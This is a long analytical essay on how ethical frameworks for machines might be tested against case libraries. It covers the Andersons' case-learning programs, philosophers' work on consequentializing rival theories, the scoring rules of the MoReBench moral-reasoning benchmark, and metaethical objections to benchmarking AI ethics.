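| Patient's refusal | Harm (favours trying again) | Benefit (favours trying again) | Autonomy (favours accepting) | Verdict |
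|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | 4 | 4 | 3 | Accept |
| A drug that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0 | 2 | 2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he is convinced he has no cancer | 2 | 2 | 2 | Try again |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring facial growth, apparently because of depression | 0 | 4 | 2 | Try again |

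The program then used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. It learned the principle that the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any avoidable harm or the loss of a large benefit. This principle also covers the other 14 cases.

The principle is sensible, and four cases are remarkably few to learn it from. But before the program starts, somebody has to answer the hardest question, which is whether the refusal is fully autonomous. An expert who considered a strict religious upbringing to be outside pressure would give the antibiotic refusal +1 instead of +2, and under the principle, the worker would then have to try again.

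The list of duties also rules out some theories from the start. Anderson and colleagues reject every theory based on a single absolute principle, including utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, because they think such theories overlook conflicts between obligations. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues instead that a properly programmed machine may eventually have just one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, which means achieving enough of it, not necessarily the maximum. The three duties also leave out promises, so nobody could record the robot's promise of privacy to the resident with the heart tablets.

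The scoring scale also excludes frameworks, though less obviously. Suppose a framework gives the three duties positive weights *h* (harm), *b* (benefit) and *a* (autonomy), multiplies each difference by its weight and adds up the results. Accepting the antibiotic refusal requires 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*. Trying again with the chemotherapy patient requires 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, or *a* < *h* + *b*. But then 3*a* is less than 3*h* + 3*b*, and so less than 4*h* + 4*b*, which means no positive weights give the right answer in both cases.

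The Andersons concluded that weights of this kind cannot capture how the duties are related, and used logical rules instead. But the scale is equally responsible for the failure. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +8 instead of +2, the weights *h* = 2, *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.5 would reproduce the learned principle in all 18 cases. A curator who adopted the original scale would have excluded every framework that adds up weighted scores, which is how a utilitarian program would normally work.

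### When the encoding changes to fit the verdicts

In the Andersons' later program, GenEth, the list of duties can grow. Anderson and Anderson (2014) demonstrate the program on a car that can take control from its driver. GenEth starts with a principle so loose that every action counts as preferable to every other, then tightens the principle until it excludes the wrong answers.

In one training case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object and the new lane is clear, so the car should not intervene. GenEth learns from this case not to prefer an action that overrides the driver. In another case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take over. GenEth then adds an alternative condition, that an action is preferable if it better keeps the car in its lane. After six cases, the principle has five alternative conditions, which roughly require the car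 to stay in its lane, avoid collisions, protect people from harm, and prevent speeding unless the driver may be speeding to save a life.

Sometimes two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. If the ethicists stand by both verdicts, they must find a difference between the cases, either by adding a feature that only one case has or by widening the range of scores for an existing feature. For example, the range for preventing harm to people originally ran from −1 to +1. It became −2 to +2 when the ethicist entered a case in which sudden braking for a bale of hay would cause the car behind to hit the driver's.

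This is a good way to discover what experts care about, but it cannot test a framework, because the encoding keeps changing until the verdicts fit. Anderson and Anderson did run a separate check. They put 28 questions from four fields to five ethicists, who agreed with GenEth's principles on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. However, 60% of the questions were training cases, and one of the ethicists belonged to the project and agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. The most contested field was the one MedEthEx had dealt with, patients who refuse treatment. (Where experts disagree about the ethics, the Andersons would sometimes keep a human in charge, as they explain in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019).)

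### Turning a rule against lying into a ranking of outcomes

Philosophers have found that they can adjust a whole theory in much the same way. Consequentialism, in its broad sense, is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. Utilitarians rank outcomes by well-being, but other consequentialists may rank them differently. Philosophers "consequentialize" a rival theory by finding a ranking of outcomes that makes consequentialism give the same verdicts.

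In 1993, James Dreier published a method that takes whatever features of an act a rival theory treats as relevant and builds them into the act's consequences. Brown (2011) quotes it in *Consequentialize This*.

Suppose the rival theory is an absolute rule against lying, and the nurse asks the robot whether the resident has been taking his tablets. Lying would produce a total well-being of 90, telling the truth 70 and refusing to answer 60. (The figures are made up.) A utilitarian robot would lie. A consequentialist can match the rule in four steps:

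1. **Count the lie as part of the outcome, and penalise it.** With a penalty of 50, lying scores 40 and telling the truth wins. But the robot would still lie whenever a lie gained more than 50, and the rule allows no exceptions.
2. **Rank every outcome that contains a lie below every outcome that does not.** Well-being now matters only when two outcomes contain the same number of lies.
3. **Count only the agent's own lies.** Otherwise the robot would have to lie whenever its one lie prevented two nurses from lying. S. Andrew Schroeder (2017), in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, describes the result as roughly that each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies.
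4. **Count only the lie the agent would tell now.** Otherwise the robot would have to lie today if that saved it from telling two lies tomorrow.

A robot that always chooses the highest-ranked outcome will now obey the rule whenever it has an honest option. Bonnemains and colleagues did something similar when they tried adding a fact to the bridge case, "not become a murderer", and ranked it above five lives. Under one of their rules for comparing sets, saving five lives was then no longer preferable to the benefits of doing nothing.

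Engineers can do the same with a utility function. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, describe a hospital robot whose designers can support, or in effect enforce, particular decisions by adjusting its utilities. Baum and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Suppose the robot has enough battery power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to return to its charger afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. To maximise expected utility, the robot may have to leave and recharge. Baum and colleagues think it plausible that the robot should stay, and that in some situations of this kind no assignment of utilities would produce the right decision.

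The designers could get the right decision just by ranking "the robot abandoned a dying patient" below everything else, as a consequentializer would reply. But Baum and colleagues also want guarantees that people can understand and trust, and an explicit rule against abandoning patients is easier to check than a table of utilities with the same effect.

### The limits that Brown proved

Brown shows that some theories cannot be consequentialized, at least on a strict definition. He takes consequentialism to say that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds, and that everybody always ought to bring about the best world available. Let R(*i*, A) be the options that a theory permits agent *i* to choose from a set A. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

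- **Agent neutrality.** R(*i*, A) = R(*j*, A) for any two agents. Whatever is right for one person is right for anyone else with the same options.
- **No moral dilemmas.** R(*i*, A) is never empty, so at least one option is always right.
- **Dominance.** If *x* is right and *y* is wrong in one situation where both are available, then *y* is wrong in every situation where *x* is available.

A theory with a single ranking clearly meets all three conditions. To prove the converse, Brown builds the ranking from the theory's verdicts, placing *y* at least as high as *x* if the theory permits *y* when *x* and *y* are the only options. Because there are no dilemmas, the ranking covers every pair. Dominance then makes the ranking consistent and extends it to larger sets of options, and agent neutrality makes it the same for everyone.

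The finished ranking for the rule against lying violates agent neutrality. If the robot and the nurse each had to choose between a world where only the robot lies and one where only the nurse lies, each would have to choose the world where the other lies.

A theory with two absolute rules can violate the condition about dilemmas. If the robot may never lie or reveal a secret, and the nurse would guess the truth from a refusal to answer, every option is wrong. The double-effect test of Bonnemains and colleagues violates the same condition when it condemns both pushing the man and doing nothing.

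Satisficing theories can violate dominance. Brown's example can be adapted to the care home. Suppose persuading the resident yields a well-being of 120, telling the nurse 100 and keeping quiet 80. An option is right if it yields at least 80% of the best available total. The threshold is then 96, so telling the nurse is right and keeping quiet is wrong. If persuasion becomes impossible because the resident refuses to discuss the matter, the threshold falls to 80 and keeping quiet becomes right, although the robot could still tell the nurse. No fixed ranking of outcomes gives both verdicts on keeping quiet.

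Consequentializers have several replies. Dreier accepts that moral dilemmas are a problem, but he considers any theory that implies them implausible and so sees no need to match it. Others would allow circular rankings, in which each of three outcomes is worse than one of the others. The usual reply about agent neutrality is to let the ranking vary from person to person, but Brown objects that people would then no longer share a single good to maximise. Nathan Howard disagrees with Brown for a different reason, arguing in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that even a value shared by everyone is consistent with rules like the one against lying.

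Brown thinks the limits are good news for consequentialists, because a theory that fitted every possible set of verdicts would rule nothing out. His theorem is also useful to the curators of a case library. The only single verdict that can count against consequentialism as a whole is that every option is wrong, because some ranking will fit any other. A pattern of verdicts can also count against it, but finding one requires groups of cases in which different agents face the same options, or in which one option is removed and the rest stay. Most of the examples in ETHICS could not reveal such a pattern, because they do not set out the alternatives.

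### Same verdicts, different reasons

Philosophers disagree about what it means when a theory and its consequentialist version give the same verdicts in every possible case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* entry, Dreier thinks the two are one theory in different notation, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. On his view, the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is unimportant.

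Douglas Portmore thinks the distinction matters and favors consequentialism. In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), he argues that any plausible rival can be consequentialized. This appeals to people who find it compelling that an act's outcome determines whether it is right, but who cannot accept utilitarian verdicts, such as that it is permissible to kill an innocent person for a slight gain in total pleasure. Portmore ranks outcomes by what each agent ought to prefer. He would sooner give up one of the rival's verdicts than adopt an absurd ranking to preserve it.

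Some critics think these rankings are a gimmick, and others say they get the explanation backwards. W. D. Ross held that if breaking a promise is bad, that is only because it is wrong, so its badness cannot explain its wrongness. Christopher Howard imagines that the mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that a consequentializer has to explain your duty not to kill by your preference for keeping your own hands clean, when the real reason is the value of the person you would be killing. The encyclopedia entry offers a reply on the consequentializer's behalf, which is that you ought to prefer not to kill that person because you owe them respect, and this preference is why killing them is wrong. *The Good of Consequentialized Deontology* reviews the project and concludes that it cannot achieve any of its goals.

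Rival theories can also be adjusted to match each other's verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to "Kantianize" utilitarianism by combining the principle that right acts show proper respect for humanity with the claim that an act does so if and only if it maximises pleasure. The resulting theory is Kantian in name but gives only utilitarian verdicts. A perfect match between two theories' verdicts is therefore no evidence for either theory.

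Theories that give the same verdicts can still differ in ways that matter. Suppose one person believes that acts are right because God wills them and that God wills the greatest total pleasure, while another is a plain utilitarian. The two agree on every case. But if the believer became convinced that God wills cruelty, he would have to conclude that cruelty is right, and the utilitarian would not. Comparing their verdicts on a library of cases would not reveal this difference, because it lies entirely in their reasons.

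### Fixing the inputs before seeing the verdicts

A framework can fail a test only if its supporters cannot change its inputs afterwards. In the first utilitarian calculation for the hidden heart tablets, telling had an expected loss of 7 and keeping quiet had an expected loss of 10, so the framework favoured telling. If the library's verdict were "keep quiet", the person encoding the case could match it by raising the harm assigned to the betrayal from 5 to 9. Nobody could call this change illegitimate, because the new figure is no less reasonable than the old one.

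A fair trial would therefore require each framework's supporters to publish their inputs in advance: the features they count, the scale for scoring them, the ranking or weights, and a procedure for wording maxims or collecting objections. People who had not seen the verdicts would then encode the cases. If two of them encoded each case separately, the organisers could find out how often the framework's answer depended on who did the encoding. Supporters could still adjust a framework using some of the cases, provided they were tested on others. (How many adjustable parts a framework should have is a question about overfitting.)

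This is difficult with famous cases, because almost everyone who could encode the case of the man on the bridge already knows that most people think it wrong to push him. It would work better with new cases like those Feng and colleagues generated from their seed questions.

Even if the inputs are published, a library of past cases cannot distinguish between two theories that give the same verdict in every case, such as the rule against lying and its consequentialist version. A high score would support the verdicts they share, but their supporters would have to argue about the reasons in some other way.

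## Running frameworks on the same cases and scoring them

Once the supporters of each framework have published its inputs, the organisers can run every framework on the library and count how often it matches the recorded verdicts. Besides the framework itself, the score depends on how faithfully the executor applied it, the rule for awarding points, and which cases the library contains.

### A robot with several theories on file

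The pill-sorting robot that Chen and colleagues designed comes close to the proposed trial because it stores what several theories recommend in the same situations. In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner had planned to test utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and Ross's list of duties one at a time, in pill sorting and in a game that the robot might lose on purpose to a child. They would then compare the results with a combined system that uses moral emotions such as guilt and empathy to select the theory to follow. They had two standards in mind, the consensus of ethicists and "folk morality", meaning what ordinary people typically choose.

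The robot stores the ethicists' answers and has no program for any of these theories. By the time Chen and colleagues described the robot, the list no longer included Ross's duties but had grown to five theories: utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, virtue ethics, the ethics of care, and a theory of social justice based on the work of John Rawls. A sixth set of cases holds the general public's answers.

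Each case contains a set of probabilities instead of a single verdict. The robot uses them as follows:

1. The designers choose a theory in advance.
2. The robot observes its two features, the person's performance and mood.
3. It finds the nearest case in that theory's set, for example by measuring the distance between the two lists of features.
4. It picks an action at random, using the probabilities in the case as weights, and then a gesture to go with it.

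With two features that each take two values, only four situations are possible. A case library that covers all four will always contain an exact match, so the robot never has to reason by analogy.

The random choice in the last step would affect a framework's score. Suppose 70% of the ethicists' utilitarian answers favour false encouragement in some situation and 30% favour honesty. A robot that always gave false encouragement would agree with a randomly chosen answer 70% of the time, but one that chose at random with those weights would agree only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Its score would be 12 points lower even though the theory and the survey data are the same.

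Chen and colleagues had not yet compared the theories. They were still building the system, and the moral emotions had become a possible extension. The test they planned to run with people would show how acceptable people find the ethicists' reading of each theory in four situations. Testing whether a machine can apply a theory to an unfamiliar case would require many more cases and an executor that does its own reasoning.

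### How MoReBench scores reasoning

*MoReBench*, released in October 2025, tests how language models reason about 1,000 moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas come from people seeking advice, and others put an AI system in charge of a decision. For each dilemma, an expert wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for what good reasoning should include or avoid, and another expert reviewed it. In all, 53 people with training or experience in moral philosophy produced 23,018 criteria.

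In one dilemma, the leader of a Himalayan research expedition notices that Alex, the team's most reliable climber, has early signs of altitude sickness. The leader must turn back or press on for medical data. Every criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. Considering how Alex's condition could affect the other climbers is worth +3, and recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague is worth −3.

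A language model judges the reasoning by answering yes or no for each criterion. On a sample of 7,176 answers, the model agreed with one expert slightly more closely than another expert did, scoring 77 versus 75 out of 100 on a measure of agreement.

The verbal description of the scoring rule is clear. A piece of reasoning that meets every positive criterion and avoids every negative one should get 100, and one that does the reverse should get 0. In symbols, let p be a criterion's weight, and let c be 1 if the reasoning meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. Then:

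score = 100 × (sum of |p| × c) ÷ (sum of |p|)

The formula printed in the paper instead multiplies each weight by its own sign, which makes every weight positive, and then by +1 if the reasoning meets the criterion or −1 if it does not. Meeting a negative criterion therefore adds points, and the scores run from −1 to 1.

The expedition's rubric has 18 positive criteria with weights that add up to 45, and two negative criteria weighted −3 each. Under the printed formula, an ideal answer would score (45 − 6) ÷ 51 = 0.76, while an answer that met every positive criterion but also abandoned Alex and met the other negative criterion would score 1. The published averages fit the verbal description, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

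Even under the intended rule, a blank page would score 6 ÷ 51, or about 12 out of 100, because it avoids both negative criteria. HealthBench, an older medical benchmark, gives a blank page zero, but it also gives zero to an answer that meets only negative criteria. *MoReBench* was designed to score those two differently.

Longer reasoning also tends to score higher, because it has more chances to meet a criterion. The benchmark therefore has an alternative score that adjusts for length. Claude Opus 4.1 came tenth of 14 models on the ordinary score and first on the adjusted one. Adjusting for length could also change how frameworks rank, since a utilitarian calculation may take fewer words than a contractualist comparison of everyone's objections.

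### Good arguments for opposite conclusions

These rubrics are meant to be neutral between the available choices, and their makers tested this. Six experts wrote arguments of low, medium and high quality about 30 dilemmas, each for a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts then wrote high-quality arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of high-quality arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that chance could easily produce.

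This is a strength in a test of reasoning, but it means that the rubrics cannot show which theory reaches better verdicts. If a utilitarian argues well for pressing on and a Kantian argues equally well for turning back, both should get about the same score.

The neutrality is not perfect. The other negative criterion in the expedition's rubric deducts points for claiming that one option is universally correct, so someone who believes in an absolute duty to protect a team member would lose points for saying so. The instructions also allowed experts to require a particular answer in some cases, mainly those where an AI system makes the decision itself.

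### Five theories, but different cases

A separate part of the benchmark tests reasoning within five named theories. The model receives a paragraph defining the theory and must use it to reason about a dilemma. The experts wrote these rubrics from within the theory too, so the score measures how many of the points expected by an expert in the theory appear in the model's answer.

The table gives the average scores of 14 models from 2025. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer.

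| Theory | Reasoning trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 |
| Contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 |

High fidelity is not evidence that a theory is right, and these scores may not even show which theories the models apply best. For each theory, the researchers drew ten dilemmas from each of three sources, for 30 per theory and 150 in all. The models therefore applied Kantian ethics and virtue ethics to different sets of dilemmas. If the virtue ethics dilemmas were more complicated, or their rubrics stricter, the scores would differ even if the models understood both theories equally well.

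The paper's statistical analysis does not remove this problem. In that analysis, models did significantly better on Kantian ethics and act utilitarianism than on virtue ethics and contractarianism, after allowing for differences between models. But all 14 models faced the same 30 virtue dilemmas. Their similar results are good evidence that those dilemmas and rubrics were hard for models, and much weaker evidence about virtue ethics in general. The researchers could have avoided the problem with the same number of rubrics by writing five for each of 30 dilemmas.

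Scores also depend on whether the reasoning trace or the final answer is graded. Virtue ethics scores lower than contractualism in the traces but slightly higher in the final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 28 on virtue ethics in its trace and 75 in its final answer. Companies often publish only a summary of a model's trace, which may account for part of that gap.

### Were the rubrics too strict?

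Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The experts listed considerations, while the models wrote ordinary answers, which rarely mention everything relevant. So Zhu and Lazar had models do the experts' task and write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas.

Rubrics written by three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the human-written rubrics. The same models' ordinary answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9. Four much smaller models captured 81.2% to 86.2%, although their ordinary answers scored below 60. A model can evidently list the relevant considerations without using them when it answers. An organiser could therefore have the executor list what the theory counts as relevant before it gives a verdict.

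The models' rubrics also contained considerations that the experts had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared 11 models with the experts on the 100 dilemmas where the human rubrics seemed to have the most unique content. They found 5,748 considerations that only a model listed and 2,542 that only a human listed.

That ratio overstates the models' moral insight. Of the models' extra items, 2,559 concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting the dilemma in a balanced way or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, compared with 542 of the humans'. Without these items, the ratio falls to about 1.6 to 1. The humans had slightly more items than the models on consequences, harms and benefits (917 to 878). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that philosophers may not count advice about how to reason as a moral consideration.

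Their other finding matters more for comparing frameworks. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should fit most good answers and not just one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria against this rule and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed its proposed changes, and together they rewrote 5,043 of the criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of that rise was inevitable, because a more general criterion is easier to meet. The rewritten rubrics also barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scores 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scores 89.9. The two are unlikely to reason about ethics equally well, so the original rubrics may have been too strict and the new ones too lenient.

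Changing the wording moved the average by 18 points, twice the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring theories in the reasoning traces. Zhu and Lazar worked on the general dilemmas, not the ones for the five theories. If the experts in virtue ethics put more requirements into each criterion than the Kantians did, that alone could explain why virtue ethics scored lower.

### Models that do not stay with a theory

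An executor should also apply a theory the same way each time. *Incoherent by Design?* tested this with three small models and four dilemmas. In one, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the shop. For every dilemma and theory, the researchers wrote three prompts whose wording suggested the theory without naming it. They then translated the answers into logical statements and checked pairs of them for contradictions.

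| Theory | Contradictory pairs, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Deontology | 9 |
| Utilitarianism | 7 |
| Virtue ethics | 3 |

The paper's most striking figure is a contradiction rate of 78%, for deontology in the dementia case. That is seven pairs out of nine.

The figure probably overstates how badly the models behaved. One prompt stressed that the lie breaks a universal duty to be truthful and another the duty to protect a vulnerable person, so the prompts invited different answers. One of the contradictions is also slight, because many readers would see the two answers as versions of the same view. In one, whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in the other it depends on weighing honesty against harm and thinking about the long term.

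Virtue ethics did best on consistency here but had one of the lowest scores for fidelity in *MoReBench*. These results are compatible because a model that always gives the same vague answer is consistent even if that answer doesn't follow the theory. An executor must be consistent, but its answers also need to be checked against the theory.

Models may also switch theories partway through an argument. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* asked three models to reason in four steps, without telling them which theory to use. Another model then divided 100 points among five theories for each step. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55.4% to 57.7% of the time, and stayed the same throughout in only 16.4% to 17.8% of the arguments.

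These switches may reflect only small changes in emphasis. The leading theory in a step typically received about 35 points out of 100, so a slight shift could put another theory in front. The models also had no instruction to stay with one theory. Still, an organiser who asks a model for "the Kantian verdict" should check that the argument remains Kantian to the end, especially at the third step, where all three models' reasoning leaned towards utilitarianism.

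An experiment in the same paper resembles the proposed trial more closely than anything else described here. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios, once when free to choose a theory and once under each of the five theories. When the models reasoned in steps, they matched the recorded answers 60.8% of the time if they could choose the theory and 53.4% if they were assigned a single one. Without the steps, the figures were 53.8% and 54.0%.

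The recorded answers come from collections such as ETHICS and mostly reflect common opinion, so a model that applies act utilitarianism perfectly will lose points wherever the theory departs from that opinion. Lower scores under single theories therefore do not show that the theories make models reason worse. The headline figures also average the five theories together, so they cannot be used to rank the theories.

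The paper also shows that raw percentages can mislead. A program that always answered "the trait does not apply" would have scored 88.3% on its sample of virtue-ethics items from ETHICS, while the three models scored between 24% and 40%. Before interpreting a framework's score, an organiser should calculate what a program would score by always giving the most common verdict.

### A trial with 200 cases

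Suppose the organisers have dealt with all of this as well as they can. They run two frameworks, A and B, on 200 cases, each with the verdict "permitted" or "forbidden". Half the cases are about telling the truth, and half are about sacrificing one person's interests for others. All the figures are invented.

| Cases | Both match | Only A matches | Only B matches | Neither matches | A's total | B's total |
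|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-telling (100) | 78 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 95 | 80 |
| Sacrifice (100) | 67 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 75 | 80 |
| All (200) | 145 | 25 | 15 | 15 | 170 | 160 |

Framework A matches 85% of the verdicts and framework B matches 80%. The comparison depends on the 40 cases where only one framework matches the verdict, which is A in 25 cases and B in 15.

McNemar's test shows whether a split like this could easily be luck. It squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by their sum:

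(25 − 15)² ÷ (25 + 15) = 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5

If the frameworks were equally good at matching verdicts of this kind, the result would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Since 2.5 is below that threshold, A's lead is not statistically significant. A fair coin tossed 40 times would give a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. To pass the test, A would have needed to win by 27 to 13. A library of just over 300 cases would also have been enough if the proportions stayed the same.

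Scoring the two types of case separately is more informative than the total. On truth-telling, A wins by 17 to 2, which gives a statistic of 11.8, far above the threshold. On sacrifice, B wins by 13 to 8, which gives only 1.2. This is good evidence that A matches the library better on truth-telling, but little evidence either way about sacrifice. The organisers must choose the types before they see the results, because if they divided the cases in 20 different ways, they could expect about one to produce a significant difference by luck.

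### How executor error changes the result

The test takes the verdicts as given, so it cannot show whether a mismatch is due to the framework or its executor. Suppose A's executor never makes a mistake, and B, correctly applied, would also match 170 cases. If B's executor gets 7% of its verdicts wrong, B will lose about 12 matches and gain about two by accident. B then ends up with about 160 matches, and its executor's modest error rate accounts for A's entire lead.

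An organiser who knows the error rate can correct for it. Let t be the share of verdicts that the framework would match if someone applied it perfectly, and let f be the executor's fidelity, meaning the share of cases in which it gives the framework's real verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and errors are equally likely on every case, the expected score is:

m = t × f + (1 − t) × (1 − f)

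Rearranging gives t = (m + f − 1) ÷ (2f − 1). For B, with m = 0.80 and f = 0.93, t is about 0.85, the same as A's.

f is hard to measure. The scores in *MoReBench* can't be used for this, because they show how many expected points the model made, not how often it reached the theory's verdict. The organisers could ask specialists in each theory to work out its verdicts on the same sample of the library's cases. But if the executor agreed with the specialists on 93% of a sample of 50, its true fidelity could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to nearly 100%. B's corrected score would then lie between 80% and 92%, so it could be below A's 85% or well above it. The specialists may also disagree about what the theory implies. Arkin and colleagues point out that utilitarians do so when they give different weight to the number of people affected and the length of the effect.

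The organisers also need a rule for scoring cases where a framework gives no clear verdict. The utilitarian test that Bonnemains and colleagues wrote sometimes returns "undetermined", and language models often hedge. Suppose a framework C gives a verdict on 150 of the 200 cases and matches the library on 135 of them. It scores 90% if the organisers count only the cases it answered, 67.5% if they count the unanswered cases as mistakes, and 80% if they give half a point for each. C therefore comes first, last or level with B, depending on a scoring rule that has nothing to do with ethics. Half a point may be too harsh for a care robot that can call a nurse when it is unsure, but a missing verdict is no use to a car that must brake or swerve.

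### How the mix of cases changes the ranking

Framework A leads partly because the library contains as many truth-telling cases as sacrifice cases. If the curators had made only one-fifth of the library truth-telling cases, and each framework did as well as before on each type, A would match 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%. B does equally well on both types, so it would still match 80% and would lead.

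If w is the share of truth-telling cases, A scores 75 + 20w and B scores 80. A wins when more than a quarter of the cases are about truth-telling, and B wins when fewer are. Changing the mix of cases can therefore change the winner without any change to the frameworks or their verdicts.

The same effect can occur in real benchmarks. In 58.6% of the dilemmas in *MoReBench*, a model gives advice, and in the rest, an AI system makes the decision. The table shows how two of the models scored on their reasoning traces.

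| Model | Giving advice | Making the decision | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.6 | 54.1 | 50.9 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 51.4 | 49.8 | 50.8 |

Claude Opus 4.1 leads GPT-oss-120b by 0.1 points overall. If advice made up 62% of the dilemmas, GPT-oss-120b would lead. The overall gap is small because each model leads by several points on a different type of dilemma, and these differences nearly cancel out.

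A larger library does not solve the problem, because adding cases in the same wrong proportions only makes the scores more precise. There is also no neutral mix. If each type gets the same number of cases, the result depends on how the curators define the types. If they split truth-telling into "lies", "broken promises" and "withheld information" and gave each as many cases as sacrifice, truth-telling would make up three-quarters of the library. Copying the mix in existing collections would only reproduce what advice columns, engineers' complaints and philosophers' thought experiments tend to cover.

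The most defensible mix of cases is the one the machine will meet in its work. A care home could record for a few months how often its staff face each type of decision and weight the results to match. Weighting by frequency alone would neglect rare decisions that could lead to a death, so the home should also look at those separately. Truth-telling comes up every day in a care home, when residents ask about their tablets, test results or a daughter's next visit, so the home would have good reason to choose A if it trusts the library's verdicts. A rescue service that must decide whom to reach first would care more about the sacrifice cases. B's lead of 13 to 8 on those is too small to rely on, so the service should collect more of them before it chooses.

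## Whose verdicts count as correct

A framework's score is worth only as much as the verdicts behind it. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher, and Sasha Luccioni, an AI researcher, think no set of verdicts could do the job. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible, and not just hard to build. They rely on four premises:

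1. Surveys describe what people think, and nothing follows from that about what anyone ought to do.
2. Philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no right answer.
3. A benchmark needs moral facts that people can know, and it is disputed whether there are any.
4. Rare situations escape every dataset, and in ethics they may be the most dangerous ones.

Each premise rules out something that engineers have tried or might try, but the four together do not rule out every useful test.

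### Opinion as a standard

LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine website. An engineer could treat visitors' answers as the dataset and score a self-driving car by how closely its choices match the average answer. The score would measure agreement with those visitors. Concluding from it that the car ought to behave as they prefer would mean deriving an "ought" from an "is", a well-known fallacy.

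Some of the Moral Machine's creators came close to doing this. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (LaCroix, 2022) reports that Edmond Awad described the original aim as purely descriptive. But a month after the results appeared, Awad and two of his co-authors helped propose a voting system that would automate ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions.

Adding either of two obvious premises would make the inference valid. One is that a machine ought to do what the people it affects would accept. The other is that people are usually right, so their answers are evidence of what is right. If each judge is right 60% of the time and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A larger survey magnifies whatever tendency the judges have, and judges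 who share a prejudice do not make their mistakes independently. The curators cannot tell from the survey itself which situation they are in.

### Do dilemmas have answers?

LaCroix calls it a category mistake to use moral dilemmas as tests. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in a 1967 discussion of abortion. People have fewer settled opinions about trolleys than about abortion, so the story helps them concentrate on the morally relevant features. In the 2025 published version of their paper, LaCroix and Luccioni describe dilemmas as "knife-edge cases" that can reveal a theory's shortcomings.

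Using dilemmas to expose shortcomings in moral theories is hard to reconcile with the claim that dilemmas have no right answer. A dilemma can expose a shortcoming in utilitarianism only if there is some reason to think the utilitarian verdict on it is wrong. Philosophers who use dilemmas this way are already testing frameworks against cases on a small scale. Some famous dilemmas also have a clear majority answer. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves report that most people say they would divert the trolley but would not push a man off a bridge to stop it.

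Their description better fits dilemmas like that of Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. He may have had no single right choice. Recording one option as correct would be the mistake LaCroix describes, but a curator could instead record both as permitted or leave the case out.

### Moral facts or an agreed standard

Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, which make some moral claims true whatever anyone thinks. Emotivists hold that moral claims express feelings and so are neither true nor false. Error theorists hold that moral claims are all false, because there are no objective values for them to describe. LaCroix and Luccioni do not take sides, but they object that anyone who builds an ethics benchmark assumes without argument that the realists are right and that people can find out what the moral facts are.

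Many tests don't need facts of this kind. English spelling is a convention, yet a company can test a spellchecker against a dictionary. The engineers' Board of Ethical Review judges conduct by a written code, and an emotivist could serve on it without inconsistency. A benchmark needs a standard that people have reason to accept for some purpose, which is a much weaker requirement than moral realism. If morality is a product of social conventions, as some opponents of realism believe, a survey of the community may even be close to the right way to determine which verdicts are correct.

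According to *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025), John Rawls's practical aim was to identify principles that the members of a society would find authoritative and could reliably agree on.

LaCroix and Luccioni accept something similar. They want researchers to ask which values a system serves, and whose, instead of whether it is ethical. Researchers could answer those questions with a test, so the argument is much more damaging to a benchmark that is meant to measure ethics itself than to one that measures how well a system fits stated values.

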